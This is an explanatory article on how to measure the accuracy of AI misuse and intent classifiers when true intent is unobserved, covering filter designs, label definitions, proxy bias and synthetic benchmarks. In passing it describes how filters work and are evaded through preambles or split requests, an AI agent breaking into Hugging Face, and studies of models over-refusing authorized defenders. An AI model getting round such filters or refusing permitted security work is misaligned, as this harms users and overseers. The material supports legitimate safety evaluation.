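# Measuring Intent Classifiers When the True Intent Is Never Observed

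## What an intent classifier infers and why its accuracy is hard to check

An intent classifier infers a person's purpose from text, behavior or account data. AI developers run these classifiers on the traffic to their models, hoping to tell people who ask about software exploits or pathogens for legitimate reasons from people who mean harm. In principle, checking an ordinary classifier only requires running it on cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. This is hard to do for intent because the answers are mostly missing. Nobody records what the person was planning, and asking doesn't help much, since anyone with a bad plan has a reason to lie.

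A defender might ask how a piece of malware survives a restart in order to find and remove the mechanism, while an attacker might ask in order to copy it. Security specialists call this behavior persistence: the malware arranges for the operating system to launch it again whenever the machine starts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same question as its example of language that both sides share. Anthropic's published rules for the cybersecurity filter on its model Claude Fable 5 give grounds for both allowing and blocking the question, because they list reverse engineering of malware as a benign use and persistence as a high-risk activity to block. According to Anthropic, legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in who does it and under what authorization, and the question contains neither piece of information.

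In a real case from July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's staff tried to use commercial models to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because it meant submitting the attacker's real commands and payloads. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

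### How a misuse filter works

A misuse filter is a classifier that determines whether a developer's system blocks, reroutes or reviews an exchange between a user and an AI model. The filter scores the exchange and triggers one of these actions if the score exceeds a threshold.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. The classifier first scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring the reply as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. Running a large classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so one that needs less compute screens the traffic first. In one design, the first classifier passes about 10% of traffic to the second, and only the second can cause a refusal. Google's design, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), sets two thresholds on its first classifier's score and calls a full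 language model when the score falls between them.

The actions vary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fallback, in which the system sent requests blocked by Fable 5's filter to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI may delay a response while it runs a further check, and its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean they broke a rule. Repeated signals can have more serious consequences. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, software that calls the company's models can get an error instead of a reply, and a user or a whole organization can temporarily lose access.

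For several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. This method doesn't require knowing anyone's purpose. Their training labels mark harmful content rather than intent. Anthropic also sets its filters to block some requests that are probably benign, as what it calls a safety margin.

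### The measures of accuracy

Suppose for a moment that the true intents are known. Here are 1,000 invented exchanges:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of malicious cases that the filter flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of benign cases that it leaves alone: 855/900, or 95%. The remaining 5% is the false positive rate.
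- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are malicious: 100/1,000, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious: 80/125, or 64%. It falls when misuse is rare, even if sensitivity and specificity stay put.
- The flag rate is the share of all cases that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly: 125/1,000, or 12.5%.

The developer of a live filter has only the bottom row. The flag rate relates to the other quantities like this:

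flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

That is one equation with three unknowns. The same 125 flags could come from 20 malicious exchanges, of which the filter caught 5, and 980 benign ones, of which it flagged 120. Sensitivity would then be 25% and precision 4%, but the bottom row would be the same.

A very low flag rate limits how high the false positive rate can be, because wrong flags can't outnumber flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic and it flagged 0.05% of it. If at least half of that traffic was benign, the false positive rate was at most 0.1%. But the flag rate doesn't show how many malicious exchanges the system missed, since the flagged traffic could have included all of them or none. For evidence on misses, they had to rely on more than 1,700 hours of hired testers trying to get past the filter.

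### What shared text rules out

Suppose 1,000 people send the same text, and 10 of them are malicious. A classifier whose only input is that text gives all 1,000 messages the same score, so it either allows everyone and misses the 10, or flags everyone, including the 990 who aren't malicious. A bigger model or more training data can't separate the two groups, because their inputs are identical.

Write p for the malicious share among the senders of a given text. Allowing them all gives an error rate of p and flagging them all gives 1 − p, so the lowest error rate possible at that text is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Flagging at random doesn't get around this. If the filter flags each copy with probability q, the expected error rate is

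q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

which is a straight line in q, so no value in between beats the better of the two ends. With a coin flip and the numbers above, the filter would on average miss 5 and wrongly flag 495. For traffic as a whole, take the smaller of p and 1 − p at every text and average, weighting each text by how many people send it. Statisticians call the result the Bayes error rate, and no classifier working from the text alone can go below it.

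A developer may not always want the rule with the fewest errors. At p = 1%, that rule lets all 10 attackers through. No setting can catch them without also blocking the other 990 users, so a developer who thinks one missed attacker does more than 99 times the damage of one wrongly blocked user should flag all 1,000. Adding a safety margin relies on roughly the same judgment.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field, points out that attackers and defenders can use the same payloads and attack commands, but adds that this doesn't show they make the same requests in practice. That seems right. Long conversations are practically unique, so the argument from identical text applies mostly to short questions and pasted material. It can be extended to other text if p is the chance that someone who would write such a text is malicious. The same formula then gives the lowest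 expected error rate. That minimum could be quite low overall, because defenders rarely make some kinds of request.

Small differences in wording can also carry information about p. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compares two near-identical requests for a way to make software run automatically at startup, one for Windows and one for a Cisco Meraki network device. Standard catalogs of attack techniques put both in the same category, but the paper's experts rated the Windows request as quite common among legitimate users and the Cisco one as quite uncommon.

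### Why the malicious share stays unknown

The 1,000-sender example assumed that 10 of the senders were malicious. A developer can't work out that number by studying the wording, because a thousand copies of the restart question look the same whether 10 of the senders are malicious or 400.

This limit on measurement is separate from the limit on accuracy. If one in 100,000 senders of a text is malicious, a filter that allows the text is wrong only once in 100,000 times, but the developer can't demonstrate that accuracy from the text. Similarly, if adding account data halved a filter's errors, the developer would still need to know who was malicious to find that out.

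Expert judgment alone doesn't fill the gap. Linder and colleagues call their ratings of legitimate frequency highly subjective and recommend replacing them with collected data. They also suggest rating how often a request comes from illegitimate users, since the ratio of the two frequencies may matter more. That ratio is another way to express p. But traffic logs record how often a request arrives, not the purpose of each request.

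Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes a classifier meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy after weapons secrets. In tests, it caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries with no false positives. The test prompts were synthetic, so their correct labels were already known. The 94.8% is the classifier's sensitivity on those prompts, and it applies to actual spies only to the extent that they write like the test prompts.

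### What other evidence adds

Evidence from outside the text helps by splitting the senders of one text into groups with different values of p. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 senders have a verified employer and one of these is malicious, which leaves 9 malicious senders among the other 200. A filter that flags only the unverified group catches 9 of the 10 malicious senders and wrongly flags 191 people, compared with 990 if it flagged everyone. The lowest possible number of errors is still 10, from allowing everyone, because neither group is more than half malicious. Getting below 10 takes stronger evidence. If 12 accounts had earlier been caught spreading ransomware and 8 of those belonged to malicious senders, flagging only those 12 would leave 4 wrong flags and 2 misses, for a total of 6 errors.

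Verified access, meaning looser filtering for users whose identity and purpose someone has checked, works by this kind of split. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks applicants to give details of their organization, describe their security work and attest to their security controls. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the access later, and it normally requires data retention so it can keep monitoring for misuse. Monitoring makes sense because the company mostly checks the organization, while the intent behind a request belongs to whoever is typing, who could be an employee who has decided to misuse access or a thief with a stolen login. Siddik's conditions for trusting such credentials are that someone independent issues them, that they expire, and that the issuer can revoke and audit them.

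Account records can also work against a user. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes) from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Such a flag adds new information if it rests on payment fraud or a known criminal contact. If it rests on a similar classifier's judgment of the user's earlier messages, it carries over any mistakes in that judgment, so a penetration tester whose legitimate work trips the filter one day has an account marked as suspicious the next.

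Conversation history has an obvious use, since attackers can cut an attack into requests that each look harmless, and only the longer record shows the pattern. It can also move decisions for no good reason. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, put 50 ambiguous cybersecurity questions to eight models, with invented history in front in which the assistant had either accepted or refused the same question. The models complied fully 81.0% of the time after the invented acceptance and 57.8% after the invented refusal, against 75.3% with no history at all. Nothing about the asker had changed. (These were answers from whole deployed systems, so the numbers don't isolate a separate filter.)

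Later acts are the strongest evidence of intent when they exist. If the code turns up in an intrusion, the question of intent is mostly settled. But this evidence comes only after the filter has acted, and a blocked request may never lead to an act anyone can observe.

Stated purpose is the weakest evidence because it is easy to fake. A claim such as "I'm on the security team" should multiply the odds of malice by the rate at which malicious senders make the claim, divided by the rate at which benign senders do. If 30% of each group make it, the odds don't change. If 60% of malicious senders and 30% of benign senders make it, the odds double, so a p of 1% among all senders becomes about 2% among those who make the claim. An openly malicious purpose is better evidence, since few people have a reason to fake one.

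Models have erred both by trusting such statements and by distrusting them. Linder and colleagues show two requests for identical actions, copying credentials out of cloud storage and wiping the logs, that differ only in a preamble. Three frontier models refused one and complied with the other. Campbell and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a student competition in defending live systems, where every sender was a defender and every refusal was therefore a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 21.8% of those that stated an authorization, against 11.6% of the rest. Rewording the refused prompts to drop the claim lowered the 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that fall may be chance, since a second try at a refused prompt can succeed without rewording. Campbell and colleagues interpret the pattern as a failure to respect authorization. That is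 clearly true of the competition, but whether it would be true of open traffic depends on the ratio above, which can't be estimated from a dataset without attackers.

People who validate intent classifiers therefore work with substitutes for the true intent. The simplest is a proxy label, a recorded label such as a policy category or an account ban that is used in its place. Testers write cases with a purpose assigned in advance, or collect them from settings like the student competition where the purpose is hardly in doubt. Human or machine annotators judge real exchanges, and reviewers can recheck their labels on the assumption that someone gains from a wrong one. Statistical models estimate the error rates of several imperfect signals from how often the signals agree. Investigators trace what users did next, and auditors sample live traffic, including the large part that the filter never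 flagged.

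## Deciding what the label is meant to record

Before choosing among these substitutes, a validator has to decide what the label should stand for. People use "intent" for at least four things: what a request asks for, whether the sender has permission, what the sender wants to achieve, and the harm that follows. A classifier can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Four targets in one request

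The content of a request is what it asks for and any material included with it, regardless of who sends it. Authorization is permission from the owner of the affected system. Purpose is what the sender means to do with the answer. Harm is the damage that actually follows.

Take a request for a script that tries a list of leaked passwords against one company's login page. Here are four invented senders:

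| Sender | Content | Authorized? | Purpose | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester the company hired, whose script locks out 3,000 customers by accident | Attack technique | Yes | Benign | Yes |
| A hobbyist who wants to warn the company, and does | Attack technique | No | Benign | No |
| A member of the company's testing team who sells the working logins | Attack technique | Yes, for the test | Malicious | Yes |
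| A thief who fails because the page also asks for a code | Attack technique | No | Malicious | No |

If the label records content, a filter that flags all four is right every time. Under each of the other labels, it is right about two people, and which two depends on the label.

Content, authorization, purpose and harm also require different evidence. An expert can rate content by reading the text. Authorization is usually documented, so a call to the company could confirm it, but no document can establish purpose. Harm becomes known later, if someone notices and reports it.

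A label for a request's content can refer to the instruction or to the text attached to it. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) paired 1,357 harmful passages with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarizing a text. They call a task harmless based on its "inherent intent", meaning the wording of the instruction and not anyone's plans. On average across nine models, translation produced a harmful response for 51% of the passages. An annotator who reads only the instruction would label such a request benign, while one who reads the attached passage would label it harmful.

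### What "malicious" can mean

A validator who decides that the label should record purpose must still say how bad a purpose must be to count. The Model Penal Code, a template for US states' criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, provides terms for this by distinguishing several states of mind. People act purposely toward a result if they are trying to bring it about. They act knowingly if they are practically certain it will happen, whether or not they want it to. They act recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will happen and go ahead anyway.

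The thief with the password script acts with purpose, because he wants to get into other people's accounts. A programmer acts with knowledge if he sells the script to buyers who he is practically certain will steal with it, even if he only wants the money. Someone who posts it on a public forum, aware that strangers may well misuse it, is reckless. Most annotators would probably call the thief malicious but disagree about the other two.

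The choice can change a filter's measured accuracy a lot. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 senders, 10 act with purpose, 15 with knowledge and 40 recklessly, and a filter flags 8, 9 and 10 of them respectively. If only purpose counts as malicious, the filter's sensitivity is 8/10, or 80%. If knowledge also counts, the same flags give a sensitivity of 17/25, or 68%. If recklessness counts too, sensitivity falls to 27/65, or 42%, and prevalence is 6.5% instead of the 1% under the purpose-only definition.

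Each of these states of mind also applies to a particular result. The hobbyist intends unauthorized access but not harm, because he breaks into accounts on purpose and doesn't want anyone to lose anything. A usable label has to name the result as well as the state of mind. It may also have to merge some states of mind, because a typical request doesn't show how certain the sender is about what will happen.

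### Labeling content instead

Linder and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving purpose out. Senders can disguise their intent, they argue, so nobody can reliably deduce it from the request alone. Their framework rates the technical substance of a request on five dimensions:

- Offensive Action Contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying, from almost none to nearly all of it.
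- Offensive Risk: the expected harm if the sender does have an offensive intent, from negligible to catastrophic.
- Technical Complexity: the level of skill in a correct answer, from a non-expert's to that of a specialist with ten or more years of experience.
- Defensive Benefit: how much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organization.
- Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users: how often such a request comes up in legitimate work.

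In one of their examples, the contribution rating rises as the user asks for more. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack, and searching it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. The contribution becomes meaningful if the user also wants an exploit for each vulnerability. If the user then wants the model to find targets online and run the exploits against them, the rating is full or near-full automation.

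To develop the dimensions, cybersecurity experts wrote prompts that they considered benign, dual-use or malicious, then rated them while ignoring any intent stated in the prompt. Next they looked for counterexamples, which were pairs of prompts with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. They used each counterexample to add a dimension or sharpen a definition, and stopped when they could find no other obvious ones. This procedure shows that the ratings separate the prompts these experts wanted to separate, but not that attackers send the prompts with the worst ratings.

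The ratings also don't determine whether to refuse a request. Linder and colleagues give three example policies, the strictest of which allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Given the same ratings, a request to stop a network monitor from raising alerts about certain addresses passes one policy and fails the other two. Separating the ratings from the refusal policy is useful for validation, because experts can check a rating without agreeing on the policy.

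Linder and colleagues saw only minor disagreement among their expert annotators about contribution, though the annotators did disagree about how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where a Windows network keeps its password records. Linder and colleagues also rate the defensive benefit of the Windows startup request as negligible in a table but describe its defensive relevance as meaningful in the text. Simpler content labels can be quite repeatable. When two annotators independently marked 600 model responses as harmful or not, Chu and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

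The framework still uses intent in two places. Experts rate risk assuming the sender is malicious, and they treat low frequency among legitimate users as a weak sign of malice. As with the 1,000 identical messages, whether to refuse depends on the malicious share p and on how the harm from missing an attacker compares with the harm from blocking a legitimate user. Four of the five dimensions help to estimate these two harms. Only the frequency rating gives any information about p, and it covers only legitimate senders.

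### The case for judging intent and authorization

Campbell and colleagues, who studied refusals in the student defense competition, want systems to reason about intent and authorization. Defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them, so a system that judges requests by how close they come to harmful material will keep refusing their requests. They add that authorization in real security work is explicit, auditable and role-based, so a model should be able to take it into account.

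The argument is strongest for authorization, because someone can check a contract or a job record outside the conversation. It is weaker for purpose. Campbell and colleagues say that users don't state their intent plainly and suggest inferring it from more of the conversation, but an attacker writes that conversation too and can make it misleading.

A label that records only content also causes problems in real cases. OpenAI disabled accounts it linked to a Korean-language malware operation. The users had asked for help with browser extensions and cryptocurrency calls, and for a sample App Store privacy policy. An expert would correctly rate the privacy policy as harmless, but if the label records purpose, a classifier that lets the request through has missed a positive case. Linder and colleagues concede that their ratings can miss an attack split into minor requests, and they cite GTG-1002,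 a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers used an AI model.

A record of authorization would also fail in some cases, such as when an authorized member of a testing team sells the logins. What the label should record therefore depends on the decision it will be used for. A content label fits if a developer wants to withhold answers that are too dangerous to give anyone. Deciding whom to admit to a verified-access program requires a record of authorization, and banning someone as an attacker requires evidence of purpose. An excellent score on expert content labels shows that a classifier can do the first of these jobs, but it is little evidence that the classifier can do the other two.

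### How two developers mix the targets

Published policies usually combine several targets. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of use:

| Category | Examples | What the category depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, log tampering, denial of service | Mostly content; "stolen data" also depends on who owns the data |
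| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, gaining extra privileges on a system | Content puts a request here; authorization separates legitimate work from harmful work |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Content, plus a judgment that most use is defensive |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Content |

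Anthropic prohibits the activities in the top row because they offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading security software. An older Anthropic help page for other models defined prohibited use as activity that is "almost always used maliciously". That definition concerns p, the share of malicious senders, so a prohibited label describes the typical sender and can be wrong about a particular one.

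Anthropic's high-risk list includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. That condition depends on what other models can do, not on the content or intent of the request. The same request can move to the low-risk category when a competitor releases a better model, so anyone who keeps a labeled test set for this category has to recheck the labels as other models improve.

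When Anthropic published the categories, it expected to block high-risk work for everyone until it had a better way to give access only to people it knew to be legitimate. Blocking a hired penetration tester's high-risk request was therefore correct if the label recorded Anthropic's category, but a false positive if it recorded authorization. Anthropic also blocks many low-risk requests as part of its safety margin.

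The correct label now also depends on who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and verified users can apply for one of three tiers with looser filtering. Anthropic lists malware analysis under Defense Access and exploit development under Red Team Access, and reserves Specialized Access for work such as authorized tests of power grids. The same request for an exploit can be allowed in one account and blocked in another, so a test case has no correct label unless it specifies the tier.

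Every tier prohibits some content, including denial-of-service attacks and "any request with stated malicious intent". Because the intent must be stated, this is a content rule that an annotator can check by reading the request. Authorization is harder to check. In-house teams applying for Red Team Access confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic learns about the team's practice this way, but a labeler looking at one request still doesn't know whether anyone approved that test.

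Customers of OpenAI's verified-access program, Trusted Access for Cyber, must agree to a definition of cyber abuse that covers all four targets. The definition includes a harm, which is compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. It also includes dual-use activities, which are a matter of content, if at least one of three conditions holds: the person carrying them out has malicious intent, lacks proper authorization or exceeds the authorization they have.

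Under this definition, the hobbyist, the login seller and the thief all commit cyber abuse, although the hobbyist means well. The hired tester is harder to label, because locking out 3,000 customers compromises the availability of a system, but the tester had permission and no bad purpose. Two careful annotators could agree on every fact of the case and still label it differently.

With a mixed definition like this, a single yes-or-no label doesn't show the reason for the answer. It is better to record content, authorization, purpose and harm in separate fields, with "unknown" as an allowed value, and combine them afterward. If the filter misses cases, a reviewer can then see whether it is failing to detect bad purposes or a lack of authorization. The developer can also change the policy without paying for new labels.

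### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their methods to computer science. A construct is the unobservable thing, such as a person's risk of reoffending. An operationalization is the way recorded data stand in for it. COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, operationalizes reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so this measure leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes false arrests.

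A model can predict well and still be a bad measure. US health programs used models to identify the patients who most needed extra care, and many of these models used the cost of care as a proxy for need. In one model that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, even though health disparities would suggest a high level of need among Black patients. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access.

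Construct validity is the degree to which an operationalization captures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven aspects, and each one gives a validator something to check. Suppose the construct is malicious purpose and the operationalization is an account ban:

- Face validity: when someone reads through the banned accounts, do they look like attackers?
- Content validity: do bans cover malicious purpose and nothing else? Bans for unpaid bills don't belong, and attackers whom nobody investigated are missing.
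- Convergent validity: do bans agree with other, already validated measures of malicious purpose?
- Discriminant validity: do bans track something unrelated, such as poor English?
- Predictive validity: do bans predict related facts that investigators didn't use, such as the same person turning up in another company's incident report?
- Hypothesis validity: do bans support what researchers already have good reason to believe about attackers?
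- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the labels, for example by training the next filter on them?

Convergent validity is the easiest to misread. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, and that this agreement would hide the weakness they share. Similarly, if investigators look only at accounts that the filter has flagged, the ban list will tend to agree with the filter. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies several of the same aspects of validity to language models that grade text, so the checks also suit labels from a model.

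Reliability is a separate requirement. Labeling an unchanged case again later should give the same result. If it doesn't, that is a bad sign, but even reliable labels can record the wrong thing. For example, every annotator could give the password script the same content label each time without learning anything about who sent it.

### How a proxy label comes apart from its target

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, add an account of what causes the gap. They call the unobserved target Y* and the proxy in the data Y, and divide building a classifier into two steps. The developer first decides how the recorded data stand in for Y* (the measurement step), then trains a model to reproduce Y (the prediction step). Testing on cases held out from training checks only the prediction step.

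They recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child-welfare screening. You imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still be wrong. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to malicious users, and investigators have banned 60 of those along with 20 benign accounts. A classifier that predicts bans perfectly would score 100% on held-out data, but it would catch only 60 of the 100 malicious users, and a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

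Conversely, a classifier that identified exactly the 100 malicious users would flag only 60 of the 80 banned users, so measured against bans, its sensitivity would be 75% and its precision 60%. A developer who compared the two classifiers by their agreement with bans would choose the worse one.

Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of this kind of bias. With account bans as the proxy, they could work like this:

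- Outcome measurement error: investigators ban a penetration tester by mistake, or clear an attacker with a good cover story.
- Intervention effects: the filter blocks a thief, who gives up, so investigators never see the theft that would have led to a ban.
- Selective labels: investigators examine only flagged accounts, so nobody knows what they would have concluded about the rest.
- Selection bias: the examined accounts differ from the others. If an older filter reacted mostly to English keywords, ban records say little about attackers who write in Korean.
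- Confounding: something the classifier can't see affects both the decision and the outcome. A police tip may lead staff to block an account, and its owner was already more likely than most to attack.

Only measurement error applies to every kind of proxy. The other four arise when an earlier decision affects the outcome that the label records, as when a ban affects later harm. An expert's rating of a logged request is safer because blocking the request doesn't change its text. Selection can still distort a set of such ratings if the experts see only requests that the filter flagged.

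Nobody can compare the proxy with Y* directly, so Guerdan and colleagues suggest several partial checks. Developers can train a classifier on one proxy, such as bans, and test it against others, such as incident reports. They can also work out how wrong the proxy could be before a conclusion fails. Finally, they can simulate data with a known Y*, but the results may be too optimistic if the simulated errors don't resemble the real ones.

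### Writing the definition down

Before collecting any labels, a validator can put the target, the proxy and the likely gaps between them on one page:

1. Write the target as a sentence that names the person, the result, the state of mind and the time. For example: "When sending the request, the user wanted to get into a system without its owner's permission, or was practically certain that the answer would help someone do so." The phrase "malicious intent" is too vague.
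2. Say what evidence would settle a case if cost and access were no problem. If a contract would settle it, the target is authorization. If the only way is to wait for an incident, the target is harm.
3. Describe the proxy in the same detail: who recorded it, what they could see, and which cases they never examined.
4. Apply the Oracle Test in both directions. List the people who meet the target but lack the label, such as an attacker who asks only for harmless pieces. Then list those who have the label but don't meet the target, such as a user whose account a thief borrowed.
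5. Mark every mismatch that the filter's own decisions could have caused. Collecting more labels in the same way won't remove these.
6. Name the score after the proxy. If a filter flags 95% of banned accounts, report it as "flags 95% of banned accounts". To report it as "catches 95% of malicious users", the validator would also have to show that the mismatches from step 4 are rare.

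## Testing on cases where the intent is known in advance

Once the definition is on paper, the validator needs cases to test the classifier on. One option is to settle the intent first and collect the text afterward. Test designers do this by writing synthetic cases, by assigning roles to participants, or by collecting requests in a setting where the purpose is hardly in doubt. In each approach they know one thing for certain and have to assume another:

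| Method | What the designer knows | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cases | What the writer was trying to express | Real people with that purpose write the same way |
| Assigned roles | What each participant was told to do | People following instructions behave like people with plans of their own |
| A setting that settles the purpose | Who took part and under what rules | Every request served the setting's purpose, and similar people elsewhere write similar requests |

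### The nuclear classifier

The classifier for nuclear weapons queries mentioned earlier is an example of the first method. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Anthropic's Claude models (attacking them to find weaknesses), then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.

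Anthropic and the NNSA used synthetic prompts because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Starting from the NNSA's examples, Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. Anthropic doesn't say whether the published scores come from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier.

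Besides the 94.8% detection rate and the lack of false positives, Anthropic reports that the classifier was right about 96.2% of all prompts. (Axios at first described the 5.2% that the classifier missed as benign conversations labeled harmful, then corrected the story.) Together, these figures reveal the mix of prompts. Since there were no false positives, every error was a missed concerning prompt. If c is the concerning share of the test set, then

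0.052 × c = 0.038, so c = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts must have been concerning (between 71% and 75%, allowing for rounding), so a classifier that flagged every prompt would have had an overall accuracy of about 73%. Anthropic's classifier, with the same error rates, would have scored 99.5% on a set in which 10% of the prompts were concerning. Overall accuracy depends so much on the share of concerning prompts that it is better to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

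### What zero false positives can show

Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. How much a score of zero can support depends on the number of benign prompts. Suppose the true false positive rate is f. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent benign cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

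(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3, and for small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The paper gives 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when n is above 30.

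Anthropic's "hundreds" of prompts doesn't give an exact total. If there were 300, about 81 were benign, and the false positive rate could be as high as 3/81, or 3.7%. It could also be lower. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts would have a 44% chance of making no errors on 81 of them, but it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of 100,000 benign conversations. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts and find no errors.

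The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If a language model produced the 81 prompts by rewording 10 originals, they might provide little more information than 10 prompts would, and the exact upper limit on the error rate for 10 prompts is 26%. Even thousands of independent prompts would only help estimate the error rate on prompts from the same source, not on conversations that the source never produces.

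### What happened in live use

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic. It says the classifier performed well, although real conversations were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic's staff found that a second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. A larger synthetic test set might not have exposed this problem, because someone would first have had to think of writing prompts about a news crisis.

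As evidence of success, Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that its own red-teamers sent during routine testing. The red-teamers didn't know the classifier was running, so they weren't writing with it in mind, which makes this a better test than the original prompts. Anthropic calls the catches true positives, which is correct if the label describes a prompt's content. But the red-teamers had permission and meant no harm, so the catches were false positives if the label describes the writer's purpose. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the red-teamers' prompts the classifier missed.

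### Fixing the label before the text exists

A test designer can be stricter about where labels come from. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, describe a Microsoft benchmark for agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each sample has one of four labels. A benign request fits the agent's job and an out-of-scope request falls outside it, with no hostile aim. An abusive request deliberately tries to use the agent for something else, and a malicious one has an explicit attack objective. The procedure has four steps:

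1. A program picks the agent, the action, the label and the difficulty. For malicious samples it also picks the type of attack.
2. A language model, GPT-5.4, writes the agent's configuration and a conversation to match. It has no say in the label.
3. A program checks the format. A different model then grades the sample twice on five criteria, including whether the text supports the label. The sample stays only if it gets at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion, using the lower of the two grades.
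4. People check a random subset of the samples that remain.

Copty and colleagues discard samples that fail instead of relabeling them. Of 1,000 candidates, 887 passed, and people found 98 of the 100 they checked correctly labeled. The designers had planned 250 samples per label but discarded 13 of the benign ones and 65 (26%) of the malicious ones. This method discards any malicious sample whose purpose doesn't show in the text, and a careful attacker tries to write that kind of text. Some of the 65 may have failed for other reasons, such as the wrong difficulty. Designers who use this method should publish the number of rejected samples for each label and, where possible, test the classifier on those samples separately.

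The benchmark also shows how much a classifier's score depends on the information it receives. Copty and colleagues scored classifiers by macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each label and averages the results over the four labels. A language model that saw only the conversation scored 43%. Adding the agent's configuration and the organization's policies raised this to 45%, and replacing them with a structured summary of the agent's purpose and limits raised it to 79%. The conversation-only classifier scored 2% on out-of-scope requests, which is roughly what one would expect, since the same request can be in scope for one agent and out of scope for another.

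The jump from 45% to 79% is harder to interpret because the summary came from the same configuration and policies. The summary may be easier to use, but the benchmark's labels are defined by whether a request fits such a summary, so the best classifier got its information in the same terms the designers used to define the right answers. The policies were also synthetic, and a real company's documents may be messier. Copty and colleagues were careful about sampling error. Many samples share one of 35 agents and so aren't independent, so they resampled whole agents and got a 95% interval of 29.5 to 39.0 points for the gain.

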